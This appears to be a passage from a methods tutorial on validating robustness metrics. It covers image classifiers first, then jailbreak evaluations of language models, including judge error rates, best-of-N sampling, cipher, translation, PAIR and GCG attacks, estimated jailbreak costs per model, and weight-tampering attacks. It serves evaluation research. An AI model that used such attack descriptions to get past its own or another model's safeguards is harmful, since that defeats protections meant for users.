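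Finding no violations is weaker evidence. If the panel finds none on 300 randomly chosen images, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it would find violations on fewer than 1% of such images, but there may be violations the panel misses. A metric that scored every image zero would also pass, so the evaluator should report how close the scores come to the distances the panel found.

For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with known adversarial examples that attacks fail to find. They chose random changes near the edge of the budget and trained each network to give a wrong answer there by a slim margin, while also training it to resist the changes that PGD finds. They then discarded every planted example that a stronger attack could find. The remaining 206 adversarial examples, in 26 networks, exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN.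 Such a test was needed because, in the 2023 competition, one team reported proofs for every case in a benchmark where no tool had found a counterexample, and the proofs later turned out to be unsound. Designers of a new score could run it on the same networks, although the training data are artificial.

### Kendall's τ against each attack

If the metric and an attack put C pairs of models in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, Kendall's τ for n models is

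τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Because τ ignores the size of differences, it suits scores whose units have no meaning outside the metric. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) chose it to compare 25 metrics because their plots showed no linear relationship. Before calculating τ, the evaluator reverses the sign of any score, such as ROBY, for which lower is supposed to mean more robust.

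Tied pairs add nothing to C or D. Ten undefended models with 0.0% robust accuracy form 45 tied pairs, so a metric's ordering of them cannot raise C. Comparing the metric with average minimum distortion avoids most such ties.

The evaluator should calculate τ against each attack separately and against the per-input worst case. The separate values show whether the metric agrees with one attack more closely than with the others, which could mean that it misses the same weaknesses as that attack.

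Using only moderate attacks is still common. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) validates a score against PGD and Carlini–Wagner with 20 steps each, because its stated aim is to capture relative trends, not rankings under the strongest attacks. But moderate attacks overestimate some models' robustness more than others', as PixelDefend's collapse under stronger attacks shows, so this aim doesn't justify leaving out stronger attacks.

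The metric's τ is easier to interpret alongside the agreement between the attacks themselves. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the rankings from AutoAttack and from a pair of simpler attacks had a correlation of 0.64, partly because average accuracy was 0.20 under the simpler attacks but only 0.04 under AutoAttack. A metric that reproduced one of these rankings perfectly would therefore have a correlation of only 0.64 with the other. The same attack can also rank models differently on different data. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.6 between AutoAttack's rankings of ImageNet models on generated images and on ordinary test images.

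Agreement also varies with the perturbation budget. *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models* (2021) used 12 ImageNet models to test a score based on how well images cluster in a network's features. At the best budget, the score explained 44% of the variation in accuracy under the fast gradient sign method. The relationship was weaker at very small budgets, where the attack hardly affected any model, and at very large ones, where it broke them all. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that some measures of how closely a model's behaviour resembles people's became negatively correlated with robust accuracy as the budget grew. An evaluator who reports τ at one budget should therefore explain why that budget matters, or also report τ for minimum distortion.

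### Across models and across inputs

A metric can rank models well and inputs badly, or the other way round. Logit margins, for example, often rank the inputs of one model by robustness but are not comparable between models. The evaluator needs two calculations:

- **Across models:** average the metric and the attack result over all inputs for each model, then calculate τ between the two lists of averages.
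- **Across inputs:** for each model, calculate τ between the metric's scores and the smallest distortions found, then report the values for every model as well as their average.

Researchers who compare automatic scores for text with human ratings face the same choice. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) uses a third calculation, which ranks the models separately on each input and averages the correlations. This suits a metric for choosing the most robust model for a particular input.

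The levels can give very different results. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) compared scores for computer-generated text with human ratings. Across whole systems, most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Across single sentences, all of them were significant but fairly low. With many inputs, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show that a metric is useful.

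### Bootstrap intervals

A τ from a few models is very uncertain. If a metric has nothing to do with robustness, its τ has a standard deviation of about 0.35 with 6 models, 0.16 with 20 and 0.10 with 50. The bootstrap gives an interval by treating the test set as if it were the whole population and drawing new samples from it. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) sets out a version that works for any grid of scores:

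1. Draw as many models as the test has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the inputs in the same way.
3. Build the new grid, keeping the metric's score and all the attack results for each model and input together.
4. Recalculate the averages, the per-input worst case and τ.
5. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

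Redrawing only the inputs shows how much τ might change for the same models on other images, while redrawing only the models shows how much it might change for other models of the same kind on the same images. Someone who uses the metric on new models and new images needs the interval from redrawing both, which is usually the widest.

When there are few models, duplicates in each new sample can lower τ. With six models, about one pair in six consists of the same model twice. If these pairs count as ties, even a perfect metric averages a τ of only 0.83, so the evaluator should leave them out. Dong and colleagues studied 100 models, but 75 were retrained versions of the other 25. Drawing whole families of related models together avoids treating these as 100 independent pieces of evidence.

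Computing the metric on more inputs can also narrow the interval. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) obtained narrower intervals by calculating the automatic scores on the full test set instead of only the examples with human ratings. Likewise, a robustness metric that takes seconds can cover all the test images even when there is time to attack only a thousand. This works only for comparisons across models, because a comparison across inputs needs both the metric's value and the attack result for every image.

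### A high correlation from two groups

Suppose a metric gives these results on six models:

| Model | Training | Metric score | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Undefended | 1 | 3% |
| B | Undefended | 2 | 2% |
| C | Undefended | 3 | 1% |
| D | Adversarial | 4 | 46% |
| E | Adversarial | 5 | 45% |
| F | Adversarial | 6 | 44% |

Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, is 0.86. That would look convincing in a paper. The six models form 15 pairs, nine of which contain one undefended and one adversarially trained model. The metric orders all nine correctly and gets the other six wrong, so

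τ = (9 − 6)/15 = 0.20

The metric distinguishes adversarially trained models from the others, but it reverses the order within each group of three (τ = −1). Pearson's correlation is still high because the gap of more than 40 points between the groups is much larger than the differences within them.

Consider a trivial metric that uses only how the models were trained, scoring undefended models 0 and adversarially trained ones 1. Even this metric has a Pearson correlation of 0.999 with robust accuracy. Its τ is 0.60, three times that of the metric being evaluated, because it gives all models in a group the same score and so never puts two of them in the wrong order.

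Differences of one percentage point may be noise. If models D and E give different results on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about 1 point with 1,000 images and 0.3 points with 10,000. With 1,000 images, the evaluator can't tell which model is more robust and should leave the pair out. Leaving out all six within-group pairs raises τ to 1, but the test then doesn't show whether the metric can order models trained in similar ways.

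### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have faced a similar problem. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test score reflects both the trait it is meant to measure and the method of measurement. In one of their examples, a study of laboratory animals, hunger and thirst had a correlation of 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel. Hunger on the wheel and hunger in an obstruction box had a correlation of only 0.48. The wheel scores apparently depended more on the method of measurement than on whether it was hunger or thirst being measured.

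Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of other traits. Campbell and Fiske look for both in a table of correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods. Applied to a robustness metric, their four requirements are roughly these:

1. The metric correlates well with robustness measured by a very different method, such as a gradient-free attack if the metric uses gradients.
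2. This correlation is higher than the metric's correlation with other properties measured in other ways, such as clean accuracy.
3. It is also higher than the metric's correlation with other properties measured in the same way. For a score based on softmax confidence, one such property is the model's average confidence on clean images.
4. The different properties are related to one another in much the same pattern whichever method measures them.

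Campbell and Fiske also put reliability and validity on one scale, where agreement between two methods is evidence of reliability if the methods are very similar and of validity if they are very different. On this view, when a metric that uses PGD agrees with another version of PGD, the agreement is mostly evidence that the metric is reliable.

A measure can fail because it correlates too strongly with measures of something else. One test of social intelligence correlated more strongly with tests of general mental ability than its own parts did with one another, so it gave no evidence of measuring a separate trait. A robustness metric has the same weakness if it correlates more strongly with clean accuracy than with attack results.

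### Ruling out clean accuracy

Partial correlation estimates how much two quantities agree once a third is taken into account. If m is the metric, r is robust accuracy and c is clean accuracy, the version for Kendall's τ is

τ(m, r given c) = (τₘᵣ − τₘ꜀ τᵣ꜀) / √((1 − τₘ꜀²)(1 − τᵣ꜀²))

Suppose clean and robust accuracy have a τ of 0.60, and two metrics each have a τ of 0.50 with robust accuracy. Metric 1 has a τ of 0.65 with clean accuracy, so its partial correlation with robust accuracy, controlling for clean accuracy, is 0.18. Metric 2 has a τ of 0.10 with clean accuracy, and its partial correlation is 0.55. Most of Metric 1's agreement with robust accuracy could therefore come from its correlation with clean accuracy.

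Robust accuracy partly reflects clean accuracy, because an image counts toward it only if the model also classifies that image correctly without an attack. The evaluator can reduce this overlap by repeating the calculation with the share of correctly classified images that remain correct under attack. It also helps to calculate the coefficient separately for each training group, because adversarial training often raises robust accuracy while lowering clean accuracy. Clean and robust accuracy may then rise together within each group but move in opposite directions between groups, and a single coefficient for all the models would mix the two effects.

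The formula may not fully remove the third quantity's influence when applied to ranks. A simple check is to group models with nearly equal clean accuracy and calculate τ within each group. This needs many more models, and few validation studies have enough.

### What 1,344 models showed

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 models, varying eight training settings, including the architecture, the training method and whether they used extra data. They then calculated more than 20 measures on each model's training images.

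**Their main target was the robust generalization gap, which is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images.** This is not a measure of robustness. An undefended model with 0% robust accuracy on both sets has a gap of zero, the same as a perfect model. Kim and colleagues also estimated robust accuracy with only ten steps of PGD, at a budget of 8/255. In an appendix they repeated the analysis with robust accuracy on test images as the target, and the results often differed:

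| Measure on training images | τ with the gap | τ with test robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability margin under PGD | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Cross-entropy loss under PGD | −0.78 | −0.58 |
| Sensitivity to random weight changes, under PGD | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Change in output under PGD | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Size of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| Estimated local Lipschitz constant | −0.23 | −0.40 |
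| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | 0.32 |

The probability margin is the correct class's probability minus that of the likeliest wrong class. Models with a larger margin under PGD tended to have both a larger gap and higher robust accuracy on test images, so whether a large margin is a good sign depends on which of the two is being predicted. Kim and colleagues single out the input gradient as a consistent guide to the gap, but it is much less informative about test robust accuracy. Test robust accuracy was also harder to predict overall. A linear regression on the PGD loss and one other measure explained at least 86% of the variation in the gap, but at most 48% of the variation in test robust accuracy.

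Kim and colleagues summarised agreement in two ways. For ψ, which comes from earlier work on ordinary generalization, they calculated τ within small sets of models that differ in only one feature of their training, then averaged the results. For π, they did the same with large sets in which one feature is fixed and all the others vary.

When the size of the weights is measured by multiplying the norms of all the layers, the agreement depends on which models are compared. Across all the models, τ is 0.18. It is higher among models that share an architecture (π = 0.37) and lower among models that differ only in architecture (ψ = 0.07). The logarithm of the product runs from about 50 to 100 on one architecture and from 140 to 200 on another, so comparing architectures mostly compares their sizes.

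ψ varied widely between sets for every measure. For the PGD loss, it was −0.59 when only the optimizer changed, with a standard deviation of 0.69. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the gap's sensitivity to training choices and conclude that an average over so many settings can hide the underlying trend. Some of the variation arises because some sets are very small. When a feature has only two settings, such as one or ten attack steps during training, each set contains one pair of models and τ can only be 1 or −1. An average of −0.86 then implies a standard deviation of 0.51, the value they report for the PGD loss.

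Sensitivity to random weight changes under PGD behaved much like the metric in the six-model example. Its τ with the gap was 0.59 across all models, but 0.26 among models with a PGD loss of at most 1.5. Kim and colleagues explain that it mainly separates robust models from non-robust ones. In contrast, boundary thickness, which measures how far apart the regions of confident answers are, correlated more strongly with the gap in the restricted set (τ = −0.50) than across all models (τ = −0.02).

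Kim and colleagues also controlled for the PGD loss by sorting models into narrow loss bands, as an evaluator might do with clean accuracy. Within the bands, the probability margin's τ with the gap fell from 0.79 to 0.13, while the input gradient's τ changed only from −0.42 to −0.35. The loss therefore already contained most of the margin's information about the gap.

The weak attack is a limitation, but Kim and colleagues estimated that AutoAttack would have taken at least a year on six graphics cards. They compared PGD with AutoAttack on 30 models from RobustBench, and the gaps agreed closely for 28 of them. One of the two exceptions came from a method that enlarges the input margin directly, as did the two models that lacked margin consistency. RobustBench excludes many of the models on which PGD is most likely to fail, so this agreement may not extend to models with masked gradients.

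### Judging a metric by its worst environment

An average τ can be high even if the metric is always wrong for one kind of model. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) therefore judges measures by their worst result. The paper studies ordinary generalization, without attacks, but its method applies directly to robustness metrics.

They define an environment as a pair of training settings that differ in one respect, such as a network with three layers and an otherwise identical one with four. They train ten networks with each setting, which gives 100 pairs of networks with one from each setting. The sign-error is the share of these pairs for which the measure predicts the wrong direction of change. Without ties, it equals (1 − τ)/2, and random guessing would give 0.5 on average. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error over all environments.

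Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures on two image datasets. Some did well on average, but each was wrong on every pair in at least one environment. Grouping the failures by type was more informative than the overall result. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but almost all failed in many environments where the number of layers changed.

They also discarded environments in which the true difference was too small to distinguish from noise. Of 4,000 environments in which the network's width changed, only 328 remained. Without this step, a measure could be judged poor for failing to predict differences that may not exist.

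For a robustness metric, an environment could be a change of architecture, training method or budget during training. The six-model example has a sign-error of 0 between the groups and 1 within each, so its worst environment reveals the reversed ranking within groups that the Pearson correlation hides. Dong and colleagues found such reversals in practice. Models of the GoogLeNet family often showed the opposite correlations to other families, especially between attack properties and the improvement in robustness after retraining.

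The worst result across groups is reliable only if each group contains enough models, though. A random ordering of three models is completely reversed one time in six, so a metric that orders models at random has an 84% chance of a τ of −1 in at least one of ten independent groups of three. A good metric with some noise could easily get a τ of −1 in one group too. The evaluator should report the number of models beside each worst result and repeat the test on new models of that kind before concluding that the metric fails there.

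### Reading a disagreement

When a metric and an attack disagree, either may be wrong. A successful attack settles the matter for one input and a failed one does not, so the direction of the disagreement matters:

| Pattern | Most likely at fault | What to test next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An attack succeeds inside the metric's lower bound | The metric, or the code that calculates it | Check the example's norm, target class and rounding, then look for similar inputs |
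| High score; PGD fails but a gradient-free attack succeeds | The metric and PGD, probably through gradient masking | Replace the layer that hides the gradients, then recalculate both |
| High score; every attack fails | Nothing yet | Plant adversarial examples, run an adaptive attack and try a verifier |
| Low score; every attack fails | The attacks or the metric | Check the attacks with unlimited budgets and more steps. If a verifier proves robustness, the metric is too pessimistic |
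| High τ with one attack, low τ with the worst case | The metric and that attack, through a shared weakness | Examine the models that only the other attacks break |
| High τ overall, low τ within groups | The metric, which detects the type of training | Add models with intermediate robustness and repeat within groups |
| High τ across inputs, low τ across models | The metric's scale, which differs between models | Rescale the logits or features, or use the metric only within a model |
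| High τ at one budget, low τ at another | Possibly neither, if the ranking really changes | Compare with minimum distortion and check for accuracies near 0% or the clean level |

The reference measure can be at fault even when it is not an attack. Dong and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that a set of test inputs activates, has little connection with robustness. But they measured robustness by CLEVER and by a Lipschitz constant for the whole network, and they computed CLEVER on just 50 images to save time. The weak correlations they found could be due to flaws in coverage, in these two scores, or in both. Comparing coverage with the distances found by strong attacks would help distinguish these explanations.

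Agreement needs the same scrutiny, because attacks that share a weakness can agree and all be wrong. Suppose a new metric ranks the five models from Gomes in the previous section exactly as PGD does. Its τ with PGD is then 1, and its τ with SPSA is 0.8, because PGD and SPSA order only one of the ten pairs differently. SPSA does not use the model's gradients, but it still estimates the local slope, so a misleading slope can defeat it as well as PGD. Its agreement with the metric is therefore not fully independent confirmation.

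With AutoAttack as the reference, the metric's τ falls to 0.3. It is 0.5 if we leave out one tied pair and one pair that differs by only 1.5 percentage points. Adversarial Interpolation ranks first under the metric, PGD and SPSA, but the model by Gowal and colleagues ranks first under AutoAttack.

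## Measuring the robustness of language models across attacks

To jailbreak a language model, an attacker may translate a harmful request, put it in a story or surround it with pages of other text until the model answers it. Unlike changes to pixels, these changes have no sensible size under any norm, so evaluators cannot set a perturbation budget or define a minimum distortion.

The nearest substitute is the attacker's effort. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on more than 75% of requests in at least one risk domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. With random search, the cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

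Language models' output is also partly random, so the same prompt can get a refusal the first time and a full answer the next. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports scores for ten responses to each prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the judge's lowest possible score to its highest.

Deciding whether a response helps with a harmful request also takes judgement. Evaluators usually leave this to a program called a judge, which is often another language model. A judge can count harmless responses as successful attacks, so measured robustness is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on true robustness and can be either too high or too low.

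### Comparing one response with the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make two attack success rates comparable. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate estimates its quantity well. The evaluator defines this quantity by stating what counts as success, which harmful requests matter, what the attacker can do, and how to combine several attempts at one request. The estimand, α, is then the probability that the attack achieves its goal on a request of that kind.

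Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older Meta model. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, had a success rate of 0.89. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to search for text to add to the request, had a rate of 0.31.

For each request, Generation Exploitation produced eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG ran 500 search steps, but the evaluators generated only one response, using the final text. So Generation Exploitation's score of 0.89 roughly estimates the chance that at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while GCG's 0.31 roughly estimates the chance that a single response succeeds. The formula for repeated attempts shows that extra attempts alone can produce a gap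 this large. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts too, using the texts it constructed during its search.

They also tested whether the settings themselves made a difference. They generated 49 responses at every setting, using 100 harmful requests and two sizes of Llama 2. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, where word choice is most random. The rate for the best of 49 rose with temperature.

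This happens because a higher temperature makes many requests less likely to succeed but gives a small chance to others that had almost none. A request whose chance rises from 0 to 5% has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts, while one whose chance falls from 100% to 50% is still almost certain to succeed at least once. The average success rate for a single response can therefore stay the same while the best-of-49 rate rises.

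Repeating an unaltered request is a strong baseline. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, with about 50 attempts per request, and the best had a success rate of 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model the same 160 requests, unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of them. The studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60% on this model.

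### When a judge is harder on one model than another

Even a coherent comparison can fail if the requests are not really harmful. Without any jailbreak, models answered 31% to 52% of the 160 requests used by Chu and colleagues, and up to 94% in some categories. One of the requests asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

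Judge errors are harder to see. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the share of failed attempts that it counts as successes. For one response per request, the expected success rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems that get different scores from a judge with the same accuracy on both. These are the error rates that produce their figures:

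| | System 1 | System 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True success probability α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected success rate | 0.60 | 0.46 |

A reader would conclude that System 2 is safer. If the evaluator knows both error rates for each system, solving the formula for α removes the bias:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50 for System 1 and (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.50 for System 2. Dividing by 0.60 also magnifies sampling noise by a factor of about 1.7, and the correction is useless when TPR and FPR are nearly equal.

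In practice, a judge's error rate can differ between models. Two kinds of judge often misread Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Error rates can also differ between attacks. Some attacks add nonsense strings that may make the model ramble off topic, and judges can mistake these responses for compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

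### How accurate the judges are

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with people on 596 responses from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each response, and by majority vote about 45% were successful attacks. Precision is the share of a judge's successes that people also count as successes, and recall is another name for TPR. The last column follows from the other two:

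| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The bottom three are small general-purpose chat models whose instructions Gao did not tune, so a stronger model would probably do better. Still, the same responses could have produced a success rate of 3% or 53%.

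Gao recommends multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision. This is risky because precision depends on how common real successes are. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the failed attempts in this test. If attacks on another model succeeded 5% of the time, the classifier would flag about 20% of attempts as successes, and multiplying by the precision of 0.835 would only reduce that to 17%. The formula with TPR and FPR would give the correct 5% if both rates stayed the same on the new model.

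Automated judges may not reliably identify harmful responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on four open models and had people label 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed on only 1,437 (22%). On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges were right slightly more than half the time on average. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy fell to 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests.

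Yet the same classifier was right on 90% of Gao's responses, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports 82% accuracy for the HarmBench judge. Part of the difference must come from how each study chose its responses. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only responses that one judge had already classed as successful attacks. This excluded plain refusals, which any judge can recognise, so their accuracy figures don't apply to responses in general.

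A judge's false positives matter more for attacks that generate many responses and succeed if the judge flags any of them. Best-of-N, for example, tries a request up to 10,000 times with random changes to its spelling. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards.

Even a low false-positive rate (FPR) is a problem when an attack makes many attempts. Timm and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 600 responses and found an FPR of 2.3%. If its errors were independent, the judge would wrongly flag at least one of 100 harmless responses to the same request 90% of the time. Errors on the same request are probably correlated, which would lower this figure. To find out by how much, the evaluator has to measure the error rate of the whole best-of-100 procedure.

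The same judge missed 23.6% of real successes. If it missed them at the same rate for every jailbreak, even one that always worked would score only about 76%, barely above Timm and colleagues' 75% threshold. Their counts may therefore leave out some working jailbreaks.

The judge's false positive rate was highest on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 4.6%, and below 3% on every other model. The judge missed 24.7% of successful attacks on Gemini and 23.0% on Grok 4.3. Differences this small would not seriously distort a comparison between those two models.

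*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a better judge, which first extracts the parts of a response that bear on the original request and then judges only those. It agreed with human labels on 97.27% of the 330 responses left after obvious refusals were removed. All the responses came from GPT-4o mini, so the test does not show whether the method is equally accurate on other models.

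### Success rates that change with the settings

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models, using 50 requests and three judges. The simplest judge looks for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Qwen3 30B, a language model that checks whether the answer is specific and convincing, was the strictest judge on one of the attacks.

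That attack translated requests into languages rare in training data. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the phrase-matching judge, with 144 successes in 150 cases, and last under Qwen3, with four. On one model, 31 of the 50 responses that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed merely translated the request back into English. Across the eight attacks, Kendall's τ between the two judges' rankings works out at −0.46.

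The number of attempts mattered as well. In the original settings, an attack that rewrites the request had up to 25 responses, while an attack that uses a fictional scenario had one. On the Vicuna model, the rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points in these settings but trailed by 50 when each attack had at most five responses. The second test also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the response limit.

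Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B each unaltered request 100 times at an ordinary temperature. None of these requests had succeeded in the main test, but now the success rate was 100% as judged by phrase matching and 50% as judged by Qwen3. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request. The experiment shows that a single refusal is weak evidence of safety, but without human labels it can't show how many of the 50 requests the model really answered.

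An attack usually has many settings, and researchers often report only the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran an attack that disguises requests in a code at 36 settings on each of three models. They tested 100 HarmBench requests:

| Model | Best setting | Mean over settings | Requests broken at any setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
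| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |

They recommend reporting all three figures, along with a measure of how unusual the best setting is:

variant sensitivity = (best − mean) / best

For Mistral, the sensitivity is (81 − 15.9)/81 = 0.80. Like any mean over attacks, it depends on which settings the author includes. The attack never worked on Mistral at 15 of the 36 settings. Leaving those out would raise the mean from 15.9% to 27.3% and lower the sensitivity to 0.66, without changing the other two columns.

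The last column is the per-input worst case. Comparing it with the best setting is again a comparison of unequal attempts, since it allows 36 responses per request instead of one. Sampling 36 responses at the best setting might also produce some of the gain from 81% to 100%. The column also counts a request as broken if the judge wrongly flags any of its 36 responses. A fair test of whether different settings break different requests would give the best setting 36 attempts too, and check the extra successes by hand.

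### Training the same model twice

Results on one language model may not hold for another trained the same way. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 models with one billion parameters each. They did three initial training runs on each of 25 data mixtures, then made two versions of each resulting model by applying the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt.

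With only 20 responses per prompt, sampling noise lowers the correlation between models. Chang and colleagues correct for this in a way that would also suit a comparison between a metric and an attack:

1. For each model, calculate one set of refusal rates from the odd-numbered responses and another from the even-numbered ones.
2. Correlate the two sets. If the correlation is r, the reliability of the full set is ρ = 2r/(1 + r).
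3. Divide the correlation between two models by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are their reliabilities.

If the two halves correlate at 0.80 for both models, each model's scores have a reliability of 0.89, and correcting for this raises an observed correlation of 0.72 between the models to 0.81.

After this correction, two models from the same initial training run had an average correlation of 0.984 across prompts. The average was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data and 0.779 for models trained on different data. Repeating the initial training therefore changed which prompts worked far more than repeating the safety training did, and also changing the data made little further difference. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the most effective on its counterpart in 67% of pairs when only the safety training differed, but in 27% when the initial run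 differed.

However, the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model succeeded only about 7% less often against a model from another training run on the same data. An evaluator can therefore reuse strong prompts on a retrained model but shouldn't expect them to rank in the same order. These models are tiny by current standards, and the experiment counted every failure to refuse, whether or not the response was useful to an attacker.

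### Do different attacks rank models in the same order?

The results in *aiXamine* (2026) make it possible to check, because they give 13 models a robustness score from 0 to 100 under three kinds of attack. One uses direct jailbreaks, one puts requests in a cipher, and the third, PAIR, has a second language model revise the request in response to the target's answers. Kendall's τ works out at:

| Pair of attacks | Kendall's τ |
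| --- | --- |
| Direct jailbreaks and PAIR | 0.78 |
| Direct jailbreaks and cipher | 0.54 |
| PAIR and cipher | 0.53 |

With a τ of 0.53, the attacks' rankings of the 13 models are related, since unrelated rankings would give an average τ of 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.21. But the rankings still put more than a fifth of the pairs of models in opposite orders. For example, Claude 3.5 is more robust than Grok 4 under PAIR (41 against 23) but much less robust to ciphers (72 against nearly 100).

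Scores differ across attacks even more than rankings do. Grok 4 scores 23 under PAIR but 97 and nearly 100 under the other two attacks. Its overall score, the mean of the three, is 73, although PAIR alone breaks it on about three requests in four. Five models at the top of the table score between 96 and 99 under PAIR, too close to rank with confidence.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) covers more attacks, running 30 on ten models with a single judge. Some models were weak against all the attacks. For example, every attack succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo at least half the time, and the average success rate was 78.8%. Other models resisted most attacks but were severely vulnerable to a few. An average over all 30 attacks can identify the first kind of model but can make the second kind look safe.

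Averaging may still help to cancel out the quirks of individual attacks and judges. In the results of Nguyen and colleagues, the average success rate over the eight attacks puts the three models in the same order for every judge:

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Vicuna 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase matching | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| Qwen3 30B | 10% | 23% | 47% |

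Changing the judge therefore changed the ranking of the attacks but not of the models. With PAIR as the only attack and the trained classifier as the judge, Llama 2 would have ranked as the most vulnerable of the three models, at 60%, ahead of Vicuna at 44% and Qwen3 at 34%. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but this result is a reason to use several attacks even when each one is noisy.

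Timm and colleagues found closer agreement than any of these, but their two sets of attacks drew on the same 67 techniques. They built 1,000 jailbreaks by combining techniques at random, and an experienced attacker chose another 500 combinations. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks and 385 of the expert ones met the 75% threshold, compared with 18 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The success rates of the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the two models and five risk domains. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, agreement between such similar methods is mostly evidence of reliability.

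No jailbreak in either set met the threshold on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test can't rank those two. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. A result of zero is weak evidence of robustness to such attacks, which broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

### Tampering with the model to predict prompt attacks

Prompt attacks can miss a model's worst behaviour because nobody can search every possible prompt. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether changing the model itself could reveal behaviour that prompt attacks miss. Their tampering attacks alter either the model's weights, for instance through a little extra training (fine-tuning), or its internal activations as it runs.

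In their main experiment, Che and colleagues used 65 versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose training was meant to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. Eight versions came from each of eight removal methods, and one came from earlier work. They ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on every version, and measured success by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which avoids the need for a judge.

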